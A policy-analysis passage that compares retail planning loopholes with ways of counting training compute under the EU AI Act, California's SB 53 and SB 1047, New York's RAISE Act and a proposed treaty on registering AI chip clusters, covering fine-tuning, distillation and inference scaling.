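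Sprawl-Busters instead suggests treating any two stores within 2,000 feet (about 600 metres) of each other as one unit. This is easy to measure and hard to avoid, but a circle with that radius covers about 290 acres, enough to include the whole main street of a small town. Taken literally, the rule could keep out an independent bookshop because of a supermarket down the road, which would hurt the kind of business the cap was meant to protect.

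The table applies three of these tests to variations on the Dunkirk plan.

| Arrangement | Same management, side by side | Same lot | Within 2,000 feet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wal-Mart runs both buildings on one lot | Counted together | Counted together | Counted together |
| Another company runs the garden centre | **Missed** | Counted together | Counted together |
| Wal-Mart divides the land into two lots | Counted together | **Missed** | Counted together |
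| An unrelated bookshop opens across the road | Counted separately | Counted separately | **Wrongly caught** |

Under a **same-purpose** test, an official would judge in each case whether the parts work as one project, for example by checking whether they share customers, deliveries and a car park. This is closest to what Calvert County cared about, but relying on judgment gives up some of the certainty that made a numerical threshold attractive.

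The last choice is a **time window**. Under Warner's rules on dividing land, a division is "major" if it creates four or more lots within five years. An owner can avoid this by creating three lots and waiting before creating more. A longer window makes waiting less attractive, but officials must keep records for longer, and a buyer may find that a previous owner has already used up the allowance. The French rule on extensions is based on the house as it stands, so a household gains nothing by waiting. Wal-Mart's talk of returning to Dunkirk in five years suggests that a short window would not have deterred it much.

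### What to count in AI

Legislators who use training compute have to choose a unit too. They could count a single training run, a finished model, a family of related models, a group of computers or everything one company trains.

A single training run is the easiest thing to split, because a developer could stop halfway, save the partly trained model and call the rest a new run. The EU and the American states avoid this by counting all the compute used to train a model, including in later rounds. The European Commission also covers models that a developer makes by combining the parameters of several others, for instance by averaging them. If a developer trains three models with 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP each and averages them into a fourth, the first three are below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, but the fourth exceeds it, with a total of 1.2 × 10²⁵. The American laws do not mention averaging, so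 a regulator there would have to argue that it is a "material modification" of an earlier model.

The EU's count still leaves out some of the computing behind a model, such as the training of a parent model used in distillation. Companies can also split a project between them. A company that modifies another's model has duties as a provider only above the European Commission's one-third limit, and even then the Commission's *General FAQ* says it need only document the changes and the new training data.

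The cumulative count also misses projects whose parts share no parameters. A developer could train one model for programming, another for chemistry and a third for law, then sell them as a single product that passes each question to the right model. A regulator would count the three models separately. The product would usually be less capable than one large model, because each part would come from a smaller training run, but a specialised model may still learn a dangerous ability if that ability is narrow. The Commission could designate such a model despite its size, but officials in California or New York could not.

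A wider unit would catch this product, but also much that is harmless. A company that trained 12 translation models with 10²⁴ FLOP each would have a total of 1.2 × 10²⁵, though each model would be no more capable than any other of that size. The bookshop near the supermarket would be caught in the same way. Counting across the whole company makes more sense if the legislator is worried about the company's resources and conduct than if the danger comes from one very capable model.

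### Registering clusters

Regulators could also keep track of large clusters, which are groups of chips connected so that they can work on one job. Officials who know where these clusters are can ask what each one was doing, so they do not have to rely entirely on developers to report their own compute. President Biden's executive order set a reporting threshold for clusters equal to about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

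In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a draft treaty, led by the United States and China, that would require governments to register any cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 H100 chips, keep it in a facility open to inspection and monitor its use. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to stop companies from building AI that far exceeds human abilities. The treaty would also ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for runs above 10²². The ban would begin at a tenth of the EU's threshold, low enough to have stopped DeepSeek-V3.

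The draft counts chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, if they have faster connections than people can normally get outside a data centre, or if someone has networked them to work on the same job. Three standard servers with eight H100s each would count as one cluster if they were in the same building. The draft also forbids owners from splitting a cluster to get its parts below the limit, or from moving chips between sites to defeat monitoring. These rules amount to a same-site test, a same-purpose test and a ban on deliberate splitting, all of which Calvert County's cap lacked.

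Scher and colleagues chose a limit of 16 chips partly because of how long a training run would take. Under fairly optimistic assumptions, 16 H100s reach 10²² FLOP in about a week and 10²⁴ in two years. Someone with an unregistered cluster could therefore do small training runs, but would need a long time to reach the banned level. They also considered how easily inspectors could find clusters of different sizes. Clusters of 100,000 chips are easy to locate, and those of 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect that finding clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. Their limit is well within that last range, and they accept that it might have to fall to eight.

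Each government would have 120 days to find and register its clusters, with the location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers of the chips. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before anyone moved AI chips. Even broken chips would count until inspectors had certified that they had been destroyed. Scher and colleagues mention a staged version that starts with the largest data centres and works down. This would give inspectors time to build capacity, but also give governments more time to hide smaller clusters.

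### What registration would mean for ordinary users

Few hobbyists would have to register anything, because sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The draft would have governments make a reasonable effort to monitor sales of more than one H100's worth of chips, or roughly $30,000 of hardware, but would not require them to register every chip.

University departments, hospitals and small companies would be affected more. Scher and colleagues say the owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a larger data centre and use them remotely. They do not consider this too great a burden, because many people already rent computing that way. But those renters chose to do so, and some organisations keep their own machines because they handle medical records or other confidential data.

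The approval rule would reach even further. At the rental prices Heim and Koessler assumed in 2024, a run of 10²² FLOP costs about $7,000, which a doctoral student might spend on one project. Under the draft, the student's university would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors present at the data centre, who would also check that the training methods were on an approved list. Officials could look at the training data, but only under supervision and with safeguards against copying. The treaty's technical body could exempt medical technology, self-driving vehicles and other work it considered safe. Without generous exemptions, much ordinary research would have to wait for inspectors.

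If chips could report their own use, these burdens might shrink, and owners could keep their machines where they are. Scher and colleagues think that secure mechanisms for this would take another two to five years to develop, and that fitting them to existing chips could take one or two years more. Until then, the draft relies on physical inspection.

### Training across separate clusters

Robi Rahman of MIRI finds in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) that developers can weaken limits on cluster size by training one model across separate clusters, though the cost rises steeply with the scale of the training. Governments can respond in several ways, which differ greatly in how much they burden people who have done nothing wrong.

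Scher and colleagues' draft already includes a limit on memory as well as computing power. The memory limit makes small clusters less useful for this kind of training, and it is easy to add to a registry because officials can look up a chip's memory as easily as its speed. It may also cover some people who only run existing models, since running a large model also takes a lot of memory.

Lowering the limit from 16 H100s to eight would slow unregistered training further. An unregistered cluster would then need two weeks to reach 10²² FLOP and four years to reach 10²⁴. A laboratory could keep one standard server unregistered instead of two. *The Closing Window* warns that each reduction makes tracking harder and more intrusive, and the number of sites inspectors would have to find could grow quickly.

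*The Closing Window* also suggests that internet providers could look for suspicious patterns of data transfer between sites, but acknowledges that a competent developer might be able to hide them. Providers would have to watch many customers' traffic to find a few offenders, and some innocent customers, such as a film studio moving huge files between offices, might also look suspicious. This monitoring seems worthwhile only if officials already have a reason to watch a particular site.

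Whistleblower programmes and inspections of suspected sites burden ordinary users much less, because they begin with evidence about a particular project. A secret project needs skilled staff, and any of them might report it. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier AI research, so intelligence agencies might also notice if several of them disappeared into an unknown organisation. But under the draft, inspections would need consensus approval from a council that initially consists of the United States and China, so either government could probably block one.

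Rahman concludes that existing technical measures are insufficient, but that tracking chips by both computing power and memory would make evasion much more expensive. Rahman expects that this, combined with whistleblowers, inspections and intelligence work, would make it possible to monitor distributed training again. This is plausible, but nobody has tried it. The treaty, the analysis of its weakness and most of the proposed remedies come from researchers at the same institute.

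The limit would also have to fall as training methods improved. Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. The largest safe unregistered cluster would then shrink at the same rate, from 16 H100s to about five after one year, two after two years and less than one after three. Governments would eventually have to monitor consumer computers, which Scher and colleagues reject as morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. The draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient AI. They acknowledge that restricting research is normally a bad idea, and it would be a very large sacrifice to make to keep a size threshold workable.

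A registry that only helped enforce today's laws could be much less intrusive. By the same calculation, a cluster would need about 160 H100s to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in two years, and about 1,600 to reach the American threshold of 10²⁶. At 2025 prices, those chips would cost around $5 million and $50 million. Registration at these levels would spare nearly all hobbyists and most university departments, and inspectors would have fewer and larger sites to look for. But developers could combine larger unregistered clusters, so officials would have to rely more on whistleblowers and inspections to catch them.

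## Fine-tuning and reusing existing models

A developer can further train a finished model, its own or another company's, or train a new model on an existing model's answers. Either way, the developer benefits from the computing used to train the earlier model. Legislators who use a training-compute threshold then have to decide how much of that earlier computing to count and who is responsible for the resulting model.

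### Cheap changes

Fine-tuning is cheap beside pre-training, sometimes costing less than 0.01 percent as much, according to Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*. Suppose a company fine-tunes Llama 3.1 405B on a million examples of 1,000 tokens each. By the usual formula, this takes

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × 10⁹ ≈ 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP,

or about 0.006 percent of the 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP that Meta used to train the model. Estimates of training compute usually leave such work out. The Institute for Law & AI notes that they typically cover only the final pre-training run.

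Fine-tuning can affect a model much more than the amount of compute it uses would suggest. Pistillo and Villalobos compared three families of language models with their fine-tuned versions and found that fine-tuning could make a significant difference, particularly on narrow tasks, for less than a tenth of the original compute. They also cite a method of further training that drastically improved performance for 0.1 to 1 percent of the original compute. They think fine-tuning usually brings out or adjusts abilities a model already has, rather than adding general new ones. But even without adding abilities, a short round of fine-tuning can undo a model's training to refuse dangerous requests, which gives users access to abilities it already had.

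The company that fine-tunes a model is often not its original developer. At the end of 2024, Hugging Face listed more than a million models, and over 80,000 of them were modified versions of Meta's Llama models. Meta cannot track all of these modifications. Someone who modifies a poorly documented model may not know how much compute was used to train the original.

### The one-third rule

Under the EU's AI Act, a model's "provider" is the company that develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The Act does not specify when a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes the provider of the new version. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, it does so only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than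 a third of the original model's training compute.

For a firm that modifies Llama 3.1 405B, a third of the original compute is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would cost about $9 million at the rental prices Heim and Koessler assumed in 2024. If the firm adjusted all the model's parameters, it would need about 5.2 trillion tokens to reach this limit, 5,200 times as many as in the earlier example. The limit is also higher than the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold for a developer training a model from scratch.

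If the firm exceeds a third, the Commission presumes that the modified model has high-impact capabilities, like the original. The firm must then notify the Commission and meet all the duties for models with systemic risk. A modifier's duties are limited to documenting its own changes and new data, and having a copyright policy for that data, only if the original model has no systemic risk.

Sometimes it is unclear who the modifier is, as when a customer fine-tunes a model over the internet while the original developer keeps the parameters on its own machines. The Commission would decide such cases individually, and control of the parameters may be an important factor.

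The firm may also be unable to find out or estimate the original compute. The Commission then substitutes a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP if the original model has systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² if it does not. For Llama 3.1 405B, the substitute limit would be about a quarter of the ordinary one. For a model with the compute of DeepSeek-V3, which is below the systemic-risk threshold, the limit would fall from 1.1 × 10²⁴ to 3.3 × 10²², a 33-fold reduction. Firms that modify models therefore have a good reason to ask for the original figure, but two firms that make identical changes to the same model could have different duties if only one of them obtains it.

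The Commission's consultation draft had proposed a much lower, fixed limit of around 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General Purpose AI Guidelines*. A firm fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B would have reached that limit after about 1.2 billion tokens, slightly more than the million examples described above contain.

### Is a share of the original a sensible measure?

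The Commission prefers a share because it wants to treat modifiers equally whatever the size of the model. The argument is easy to check with the formula. The modification takes 6 × P × D(new) operations and the original training took 6 × P × D(old), where D(new) and D(old) are the numbers of tokens. The parameters cancel:

share = D(new) / D(old).

A firm that adjusts all of a model's parameters becomes a provider once it has trained on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer. Under a fixed compute threshold, a firm would become a provider after fewer tokens if the model were larger. The draft's threshold of 3 × 10²¹ FLOP allows about 62 billion tokens on a model with 8 billion parameters, but only 1.2 billion on one with 405 billion.

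But the limit now depends on how long the original developer trained the model. The guidelines describe one language model with 2.6 billion parameters trained on about 10 trillion tokens, and another with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 36 trillion. Someone who modifies the first model becomes a provider after training it on about 3.3 trillion tokens, while the limit for the second is 12 trillion. A heavily trained model may take more data to change, which would justify some difference in the limits, but the Commission does not make that argument.

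A modification's share of compute also does not depend on what the new data contains. A firm that trains Llama 3.1 405B on another 6 trillion tokens of ordinary web text becomes a provider, while a firm that uses a small, specialised dataset to give the model a dangerous skill does not, at least under this criterion.

For modifications that use less than a third of the original training compute, the Commission mostly relies on the original developer, who must assess a systemic-risk model throughout its life. The Commission reasons that the developer cannot reasonably foresee how a larger modification would change the risk, which implies that the developer should foresee the effects of smaller ones. This division of responsibility is fair if customers fine-tune the model on the developer's own machines, where the developer can monitor their work and refuse requests. A developer that has published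 the parameters can test likely modifications before release but can do little afterwards.

Although the one-third rule is a reasonable measure of how much a model was retrained, it is therefore a poor measure of how much more dangerous the model became. The Commission accepts that few modifications meet the rule today and calls it "primarily forward-looking".

### The American answers

California's SB 53 counts the operations used in later training together with those in the original run, so a firm that started from Llama 3.1 405B would have to add more than 6.2 × 10²⁵ operations to pass the 10²⁶ threshold.

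It is less clear whether the firm would then have any duties. Those duties apply to a "frontier developer", which the enacted text, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines as a person who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold. This could mean that the firm must have used that much itself, in which case a firm that added 7 × 10²⁵ operations to another company's model would have no duties, even though the model is above the threshold. It could also mean that the original run counts toward the firm's total, in which case anyone who fine-tuned a model already above 10²⁶ would become a frontier developer, however little computing power they used. The first reading seems more likely, because the legislators wrote in their findings that they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier.

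Under a separate rule in SB 53, developers that are already covered must publish a new transparency report when they release a "substantially modified" version of a frontier model. The largest companies explain in their own safety frameworks how they decide which modifications are substantial.

The California Legislature's earlier *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which Governor Newsom vetoed, would have treated a fine-tuned version of a covered model as a covered model in its own right if the developer used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations for fine-tuning and spent more than $10 million on them. That threshold is 30 percent of the original's training compute if the original was trained with 10²⁶ operations, close to the Commission's third, but only 3 percent if it was trained with 10²⁷. The rule applied only if the original was already covered, so it could never have applied to a version of Llama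 3.1 405B.

At Heim and Koessler's prices, 3 × 10²⁵ operations cost about $21 million, so the $10 million condition would have made no difference at first. It was included in case computing became cheaper. An earlier version of the bill did not include the condition, at least in the definition that would have applied from 2027, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

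SB 1047 left much of the responsibility for smaller changes to a model with the original developer. Before training began, the developer would have needed a written plan for testing the risks of later modifications. The bill counted removing a model's safeguards as a modification.

The table compares these rules for the firm that modifies Llama 3.1 405B.

| Rule | Added compute at which the firm takes on duties | Approximate cost at 2024 prices |
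|---|---|---|
| EU consultation draft | 3 × 10²¹ | $2,000 |
| EU guidelines, original compute unknown | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | $2.3 million |
| EU guidelines, original compute known | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | $9 million |
| SB 53, if the original run counts toward the firm's total | 6.2 × 10²⁵ | $43 million |
| SB 53, if only the firm's own computing counts | 10²⁶ | $70 million |
| SB 1047, fine-tuning rule | None, because the original was not covered | – |

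### Distillation

In distillation, a developer collects an existing model's answers to prompts and trains another model, usually a smaller one, to produce similar answers. The new model, called the student, can learn faster this way than from ordinary text because the answers reflect what the existing model, called the teacher, learned from much more data.

The student's training compute therefore understates the computing used to produce it. Suppose a teacher has 400 billion parameters and took 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Generating text takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, so a trillion tokens take 8 × 10²³ FLOP. Training a student with 30 billion parameters on that text takes another 1.8 × 10²³. Under the EU's rules, the developer counts both amounts if the text is private, which comes to 9.8 × 10²³ FLOP. The developer may leave out the computing used to train the teacher, which is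 about 100 times as much.

Counting all of the teacher's compute would overstate the student's. Every student of this teacher would then have a total above 10²⁶, including a tiny model that could only summarise emails. Pistillo and Villalobos use a concept from Epoch AI that gives a figure between these extremes. A student's **adjusted compute** is the amount a developer would have needed to train an equally good model from scratch. If distillation saves 60 percent, the adjusted compute is 2.5 times what the student actually used. But hardware records don't show this number. A regulator would have to estimate it from the student's performance, which gives up the main practical advantage of a compute threshold.

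The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also covered models made by distilling a covered model, if the computing for the new model cost more than $5 million. It defined distillation as using a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with similar or equivalent capabilities. At Heim and Koessler's prices, $5 million pays for about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the threshold for distilled models was far below the general threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP.

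New York's amended Act, which uses California's definition, does not mention distillation. A developer who trains a student model from scratch has not modified the teacher model in any ordinary sense, so New York's count will probably leave out the teacher's training, as the EU's does.

### Accusations of large-scale distillation

In January 2025 OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence of DeepSeek distilling OpenAI's models, but it did not publish that evidence. OpenAI's terms forbid customers from using its models' output to build competing models.

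DeepSeek responded to this suspicion in September 2025, in material accompanying a *Nature* paper about its R1 model. Its researchers said R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that they had trained the underlying model on web pages, some of which contained answers from OpenAI's models, so it may have learned from those models indirectly.

In February 2026, Anthropic made a more detailed accusation, that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed more than 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic identified the companies partly from internet addresses and account data, which outsiders cannot check. It also competes with all three, and argued that the episode strengthened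 the case for restricting chip exports to China.

Even if Anthropic's figures are right, they do not show how much the other companies' models improved. If each exchange yielded 1,000 tokens of useful text, the 16 million exchanges would provide 16 billion tokens, or about 0.1 percent of the number DeepSeek used to train V3. Training a model of V3's design on them would take about 3.6 × 10²¹ FLOP. Adding so little compute would hardly change any model's position relative to a threshold, however much it improved the model.

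DeepSeek's reply also illustrates a problem with drafting a rule on distillation. So much text on the web now comes from AI models that almost every new model is trained to some extent on other models' output. The Commission leaves publicly accessible synthetic data out of its count for much the same reason.

### Pistillo and Villalobos's fine-tuning rule

Pistillo and Villalobos wrote their proposals before the Commission published its guidelines, and partly for an American executive order that has since been revoked. They suggested that developers count fine-tuning toward the 10²⁶ threshold only if it exceeds 15 percent of the original training compute, in a single round or across all rounds. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9.5 × 10²⁵ operations and then fine-tunes it with another 10 percent. SB 53 would cover the model because the total is above 10²⁶, but under their proposal the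 model would stay below the threshold because the fine-tuning would not count.

They wanted to leave out small amounts of fine-tuning because it is too common for regulators to track and developers use it to align models with human preferences. Counting every operation could discourage some of that work.

One of their examples does not follow from the rule. They write that models trained with 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations would fall within the American threshold, but such a model would need another 8.5 × 10²⁵ operations to reach it.

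The 15 percent figure comes from a 2022 paper on scaling laws by researchers at DeepMind, known as the Chinchilla paper. From its data, Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that a model's loss varies randomly by about 1 percent, so that only a fall of about 2 percent is good evidence of a real improvement. They assume that loss is proportional to compute raised to the power of −0.15. To reduce loss to 98 percent of its original value, a developer would need to multiply compute by

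0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144.

This is an increase of 14.4 percent, which they round up to 15.

The result depends on the assumed size of the random variation. Halving it would give 7 percent, and doubling it would give 31 percent, close to the Commission's third. The exponent is a more serious problem, because in the Chinchilla paper an exponent of about 0.15 applies only to the part of the loss that more training can remove. Most of a large model's loss remains however much compute the developer uses. Under the paper's fitted formula, reducing the Chinchilla model's total loss by 2 percent would take about three times as much compute, rather than 14 percent more.

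The Chinchilla paper also studied training on broad data, while people who fine-tune models usually choose data for a particular purpose. The smallest improvement researchers can measure may not be the smallest that matters for safety. The 15 percent figure is best treated as a rough guess, with no better support than the Commission's one third.

### Their adjustment for reuse

For distillation and similar methods, Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that regulators could either cover every student model whose teacher model was above the threshold, or lower the threshold in proportion to the compute that reuse saves. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that reuse cuts the compute needed by a factor of up to about ten, so the threshold for reused models would be 10²⁴ FLOP in the EU and 10²⁵ FLOP in the United States.

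The tenfold figure draws on evidence that measures different things. TinyBERT, a small language model, is 7.5 times smaller than its teacher, and DistilBERT, which had the same teacher, is 40 percent smaller. These figures describe the size of the finished models, and a small model can still take a lot of compute to train. A developer used 50 times less compute to distil MiniMA from a Llama 2 model, but Pistillo and Villalobos do not report that MiniMA matched its teacher. Other evidence comes from reinforcement learning, where a student with expert teachers needed about 9.6 times fewer steps to match an agent trained from scratch.

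The most relevant evidence is an experiment in which the best distilled language models matched the performance of other models while using 60 percent less training compute. A saving of that size would justify lowering the EU threshold to 4 × 10²⁴, not to 10²⁴. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that their estimates come from experiments designed for other purposes, and they call for more research. The evidence supports adjusting the threshold for reuse but doesn't establish by how much.

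The paper makes a similar proposal for **model expansion**, in which a developer adds untrained parameters to a trained model and continues training. Studies report compute savings of 20 to 76 percent, and the paper suggests an EU threshold of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for expanded models, or 2 × 10²⁴ to be cautious. The Commission counts the compute used to train the original model but has not lowered the threshold to account for the savings.

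### The burden on small modifiers

The main argument against broad rules is that they could impose paperwork on thousands of people who pose little risk. A European Commission spokesperson told The Stack that many European businesses do not develop their own general-purpose models. Those that use AI have to build on somebody else's. In its FAQ, the Commission defends the one-third rule as a way to let the "vast majority" of developers build on existing models without excessive regulation.

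In California, opponents of SB 1047 raised the same worry, although the bill had a clear spending minimum. In *Guide to SB 1047*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz stressed that the bill applied only to those who spent at least $100 million training a model, or at least $10 million fine-tuning a model that had cost that much to train. The exceptions, he noted, were some whistleblower protections and rules for operators of very large clusters.

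The Commission's rule has no such minimum. A third of the compute used for Llama 3 8B is about 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP, which cost roughly $170,000 at 2024 prices. A small company could spend that much and become a provider. Its duties would be fairly light. It would only have to document its own changes, publish a summary of the new training data, follow a copyright policy for that data, and appoint a representative if it was based outside the EU. If it released the model under an open-source licence, it might not have to document the changes or appoint a representative. Most modifiers use far less than a third of the original compute, so the worry about thousands of small firms is a weak objection to the rule as it stands.

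This objection has more force against the proposals on distillation. Pistillo and Villalobos argue that regulators could cope with a lower threshold because fewer than 40 organisations had trained a model above 10²⁴ FLOP by the end of 2024. But they also mention that a team of six built Orca by distilling an OpenAI model, so the number could grow quickly. If regulators counted every model trained partly on AI-generated text as a reused model, the lower threshold would apply to almost everybody. A rule covering every model distilled from a large one, however small the distilled model, would be broader still and could include a university class exercise.

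New York's original wording avoided both problems by covering a student model only if it had similar capabilities to its teacher and its computing cost more than $5 million. The first condition would have required officials to compare the two models, and the second would have weakened as computing got cheaper. DeepSeek put the cost of V3's official training at about $5.6 million, just above New York's minimum. If prices fell by a factor of 1.3 a year, a similar project a year later would cost about $4.3 million and fall below the minimum.

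## Replacing large training runs with more computing at the time of use

A developer can also train a smaller model and give it more computing each time somebody uses it. British supermarket chains similarly turned to small stores in the late 1990s, when new planning rules made large ones harder to open.

### Small supermarkets in Britain

Until the mid-1990s, the big British chains were building large stores on the edges of towns. From 1996, planning rules required a retailer that wanted an out-of-town site to show that the area needed the store and that no site in the town was suitable. The rules made large stores slower, riskier and more expensive to open, though they did not cap store size.

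Haskel and Sadun's *Regulation and UK Retailing Productivity* uses official business records to track what the chains did next. Between 1997–98 and 2002–03, the median store in a large supermarket chain shrank from 75 employees to 56, and these chains increased their number of small stores from 1,359 to 2,859. Town centres' share of new retail floor space had fallen for 25 years, to 23 percent in 1996, but by 2003 it was back above 40 percent.

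The rules probably caused much of this. Smaller supermarket chains, whose typical store already had only about 25 employees, did not shrink their stores. In the United States, where zoning is generally lighter, retailers kept moving to larger stores. But British shoppers may also have wanted more convenience stores, and Haskel and Sadun acknowledge that they would then have overstated the effect of the rules.

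The change seems to have made the chains less efficient. Haskel and Sadun measured total factor productivity, which is how much a firm produces from a given amount of labour, capital and materials. They report in their abstract that smaller stores lowered its growth by 0.4 percent a year, but in their introduction they put the figure at 0.2 percent. Productivity in their sample grew by 0.07 percent a year. The abstract's figure matches their estimate that it would have grown by 0.44 percent if supermarkets had kept their stores the same size. The introduction's figure matches their estimate of 0.27 percent if shops of every kind had stayed the same size. The second effect is smaller because shops selling clothes, furniture and similar goods got bigger and more productive over the period, and this estimate removes that gain.

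The 0.4 percent figure is more relevant if the planning rules constrained only supermarkets, as Haskel and Sadun think likely. However, they describe their findings as correlations. A less productive shop may also still be worth having if it is closer to people's homes.

*Does Planning Regulation Protect Independent Retailers?* (Sadun, 2015) found that the British reform harmed independent shops, which such rules are partly meant to protect. The reform made out-of-town stores harder to build, so the chains invested in smaller, more central stores. These competed with independents more directly than the out-of-town stores had, and the independents declined faster. This fits the Spanish evidence that only large stores near the town hall measurably hurt grocers.

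### More computing for each task

An AI developer can also use more computing when a model answers, instead of doing a larger training run. A language model produces its answer one token at a time, using about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token. Anyone who wants a better answer from the same model can have it generate more tokens.

One way is to let the model reason for longer. OpenAI released its first "reasoning" model, o1, in late 2024, after training it to work through a problem in writing before answering. Another is to have the model try many times and keep the best attempt. If a model solves a problem 1 percent of the time and its attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

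1 − 0.99ⁿ,

which is 63 percent for 100 attempts and 99 percent for 500. A third is to run the model as an agent, or as many agents, with software that gives each copy tools, a memory and part of the job.

Repeated attempts help only if the model has some chance of success and somebody can recognise the right answer. A computer can check whether a program passes its tests or a formal proof is valid, so a developer can discard thousands of failures with little effort. Nobody can check a business plan or a new drug that way. Dangerous uses differ in the same way. An attacker can quickly test malicious software on a practice machine, but somebody designing a virus would need a laboratory to test it.

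### How much training it replaces

The most widely used estimates come from *Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023). Several later figures rely on that paper, so the table contains less independent evidence than it seems to. The second-to-last row comes from the philosopher Toby Ord's essay *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), and the last row uses new data from *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026).

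| Estimate | Tasks | Increase in inference compute | Reduction in training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Villalobos and Atkinson | General, one technique | 10 to 100 times | About 10 times |
| Pistillo and Villalobos | General | 100 to 1,000 times | About 100 times |
| Pistillo and Villalobos | Maths and coding | 100,000 to 1 million times | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| Ord | General | 10 times | 3 to 10 times |
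| Ruiloba Portilla | Hard science questions | 14 times as many tokens | About 10 times |

Ord turns this range into a rule of thumb that a tenfold increase in inference compute is equivalent to a roughly fivefold (10^0.7) increase in training compute. By this rule, a developer who used ten times less training compute would need about 27 (10^(1/0.7)) times as much inference compute to make up for it.

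Ruiloba Portilla wrote the post during a fellowship at MIRI, whose draft treaty depends on compute thresholds. Models in one band of training compute needed about 111,000 tokens to score 70 percent on a test of difficult science questions, while those with roughly a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million. The post describes this difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or 25-fold, but 1.6 million is only about 14 times 111,000. The increase in computing may be even smaller, because models with less training tend to have fewer parameters and so use less computing per token. The post also compares different models, whose developers may have used better or worse methods.

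A cleaner comparison in the same post is between two OpenAI models released on the same day, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI used about nine times as much compute to train the larger one. The larger model scored higher at every level of inference. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it also gained about five times as much per additional token as the smaller one. On tau2-bench, an easier test, the smaller model gained more. If this pattern holds, inference replaces training least well on the hardest tasks, which probably include many of the dangerous ones. This is only one pair of models, though, and Ord expects the gains from inference to be largest on tasks that take people a long time.

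Extra inference can also replace only a limited amount of training compute. Pistillo and Villalobos report that performance on general tasks usually levels off once inference has substituted for a roughly 100-fold increase in training compute. In maths and coding it levels off later. Ruiloba Portilla found plateaus among models from every half-year in the data, although newer models could usually use more tokens before reaching one. Some of this flattening may occur because no model can score above 100 percent on a test.

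Companies are trying to make these plateaus begin at larger amounts of computing. Ord points out that OpenAI demonstrated its o3 model using 10,000 times as much computing as its smallest reasoning model, o1-mini. An older model would probably waste most of that computing. Its developer would first have to train it to use long reasoning well, but this can take little computing compared with the original training. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* reviewed techniques that improve a finished model and found that the one-time computing they required was always below 10 percent of that used in pre-training, and often below 0.1 percent.

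### Training is paid for once

A developer pays for training once but for inference every time somebody uses the model. Whether a smaller model saves money therefore depends on how many tasks it will do. If T is training compute and I is the inference compute per task, the two options use the same total computing after

(T(large) − T(small)) / (I(small) − I(large))

tasks. Suppose a company could train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP, or train one with 10²⁵ and use 27 times as much inference per task to get the same results. The smaller model saves 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP in training. The token counts in the table assume that the larger model has 200 billion parameters.

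| Inference per task, larger model | Approximate tokens | Smaller model uses less computing for up to |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ FLOP | 2,500 | 3.5 billion tasks |
| 10¹⁷ FLOP | 250,000 | 35 million tasks |
| 10¹⁹ FLOP | 25 million | 350,000 tasks |

A chatbot with 100 million users who each ask five questions a day answers 3.5 billion questions a week. A company with that many customers should pay for a large training run, but a laboratory that wants to solve a few hundred difficult research problems should instead use more computing on each problem.

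Mass use can instead lead developers to use more compute in training. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* describes how they train a small model on more data than is efficient for training alone, because a smaller model costs less to run. This "overtraining" brings a model of a given ability closer to a legal training-compute threshold.

Someone who wants to do harm may need very few answers, so the extra inference would cost them almost nothing. Suppose an ordinary answer from a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP takes 10¹⁵ FLOP. By Ord's rule, matching a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 720 times as much, or 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. At the rental prices Heim and Koessler assumed in 2024, that is about 50 cents. Even if chips were a tenth as efficient at inference as at training, the price would be $5. Almost anyone can afford that, so the public's protection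 has to come from the plateau or from the model's inability to do the task at all.

### Ord's argument

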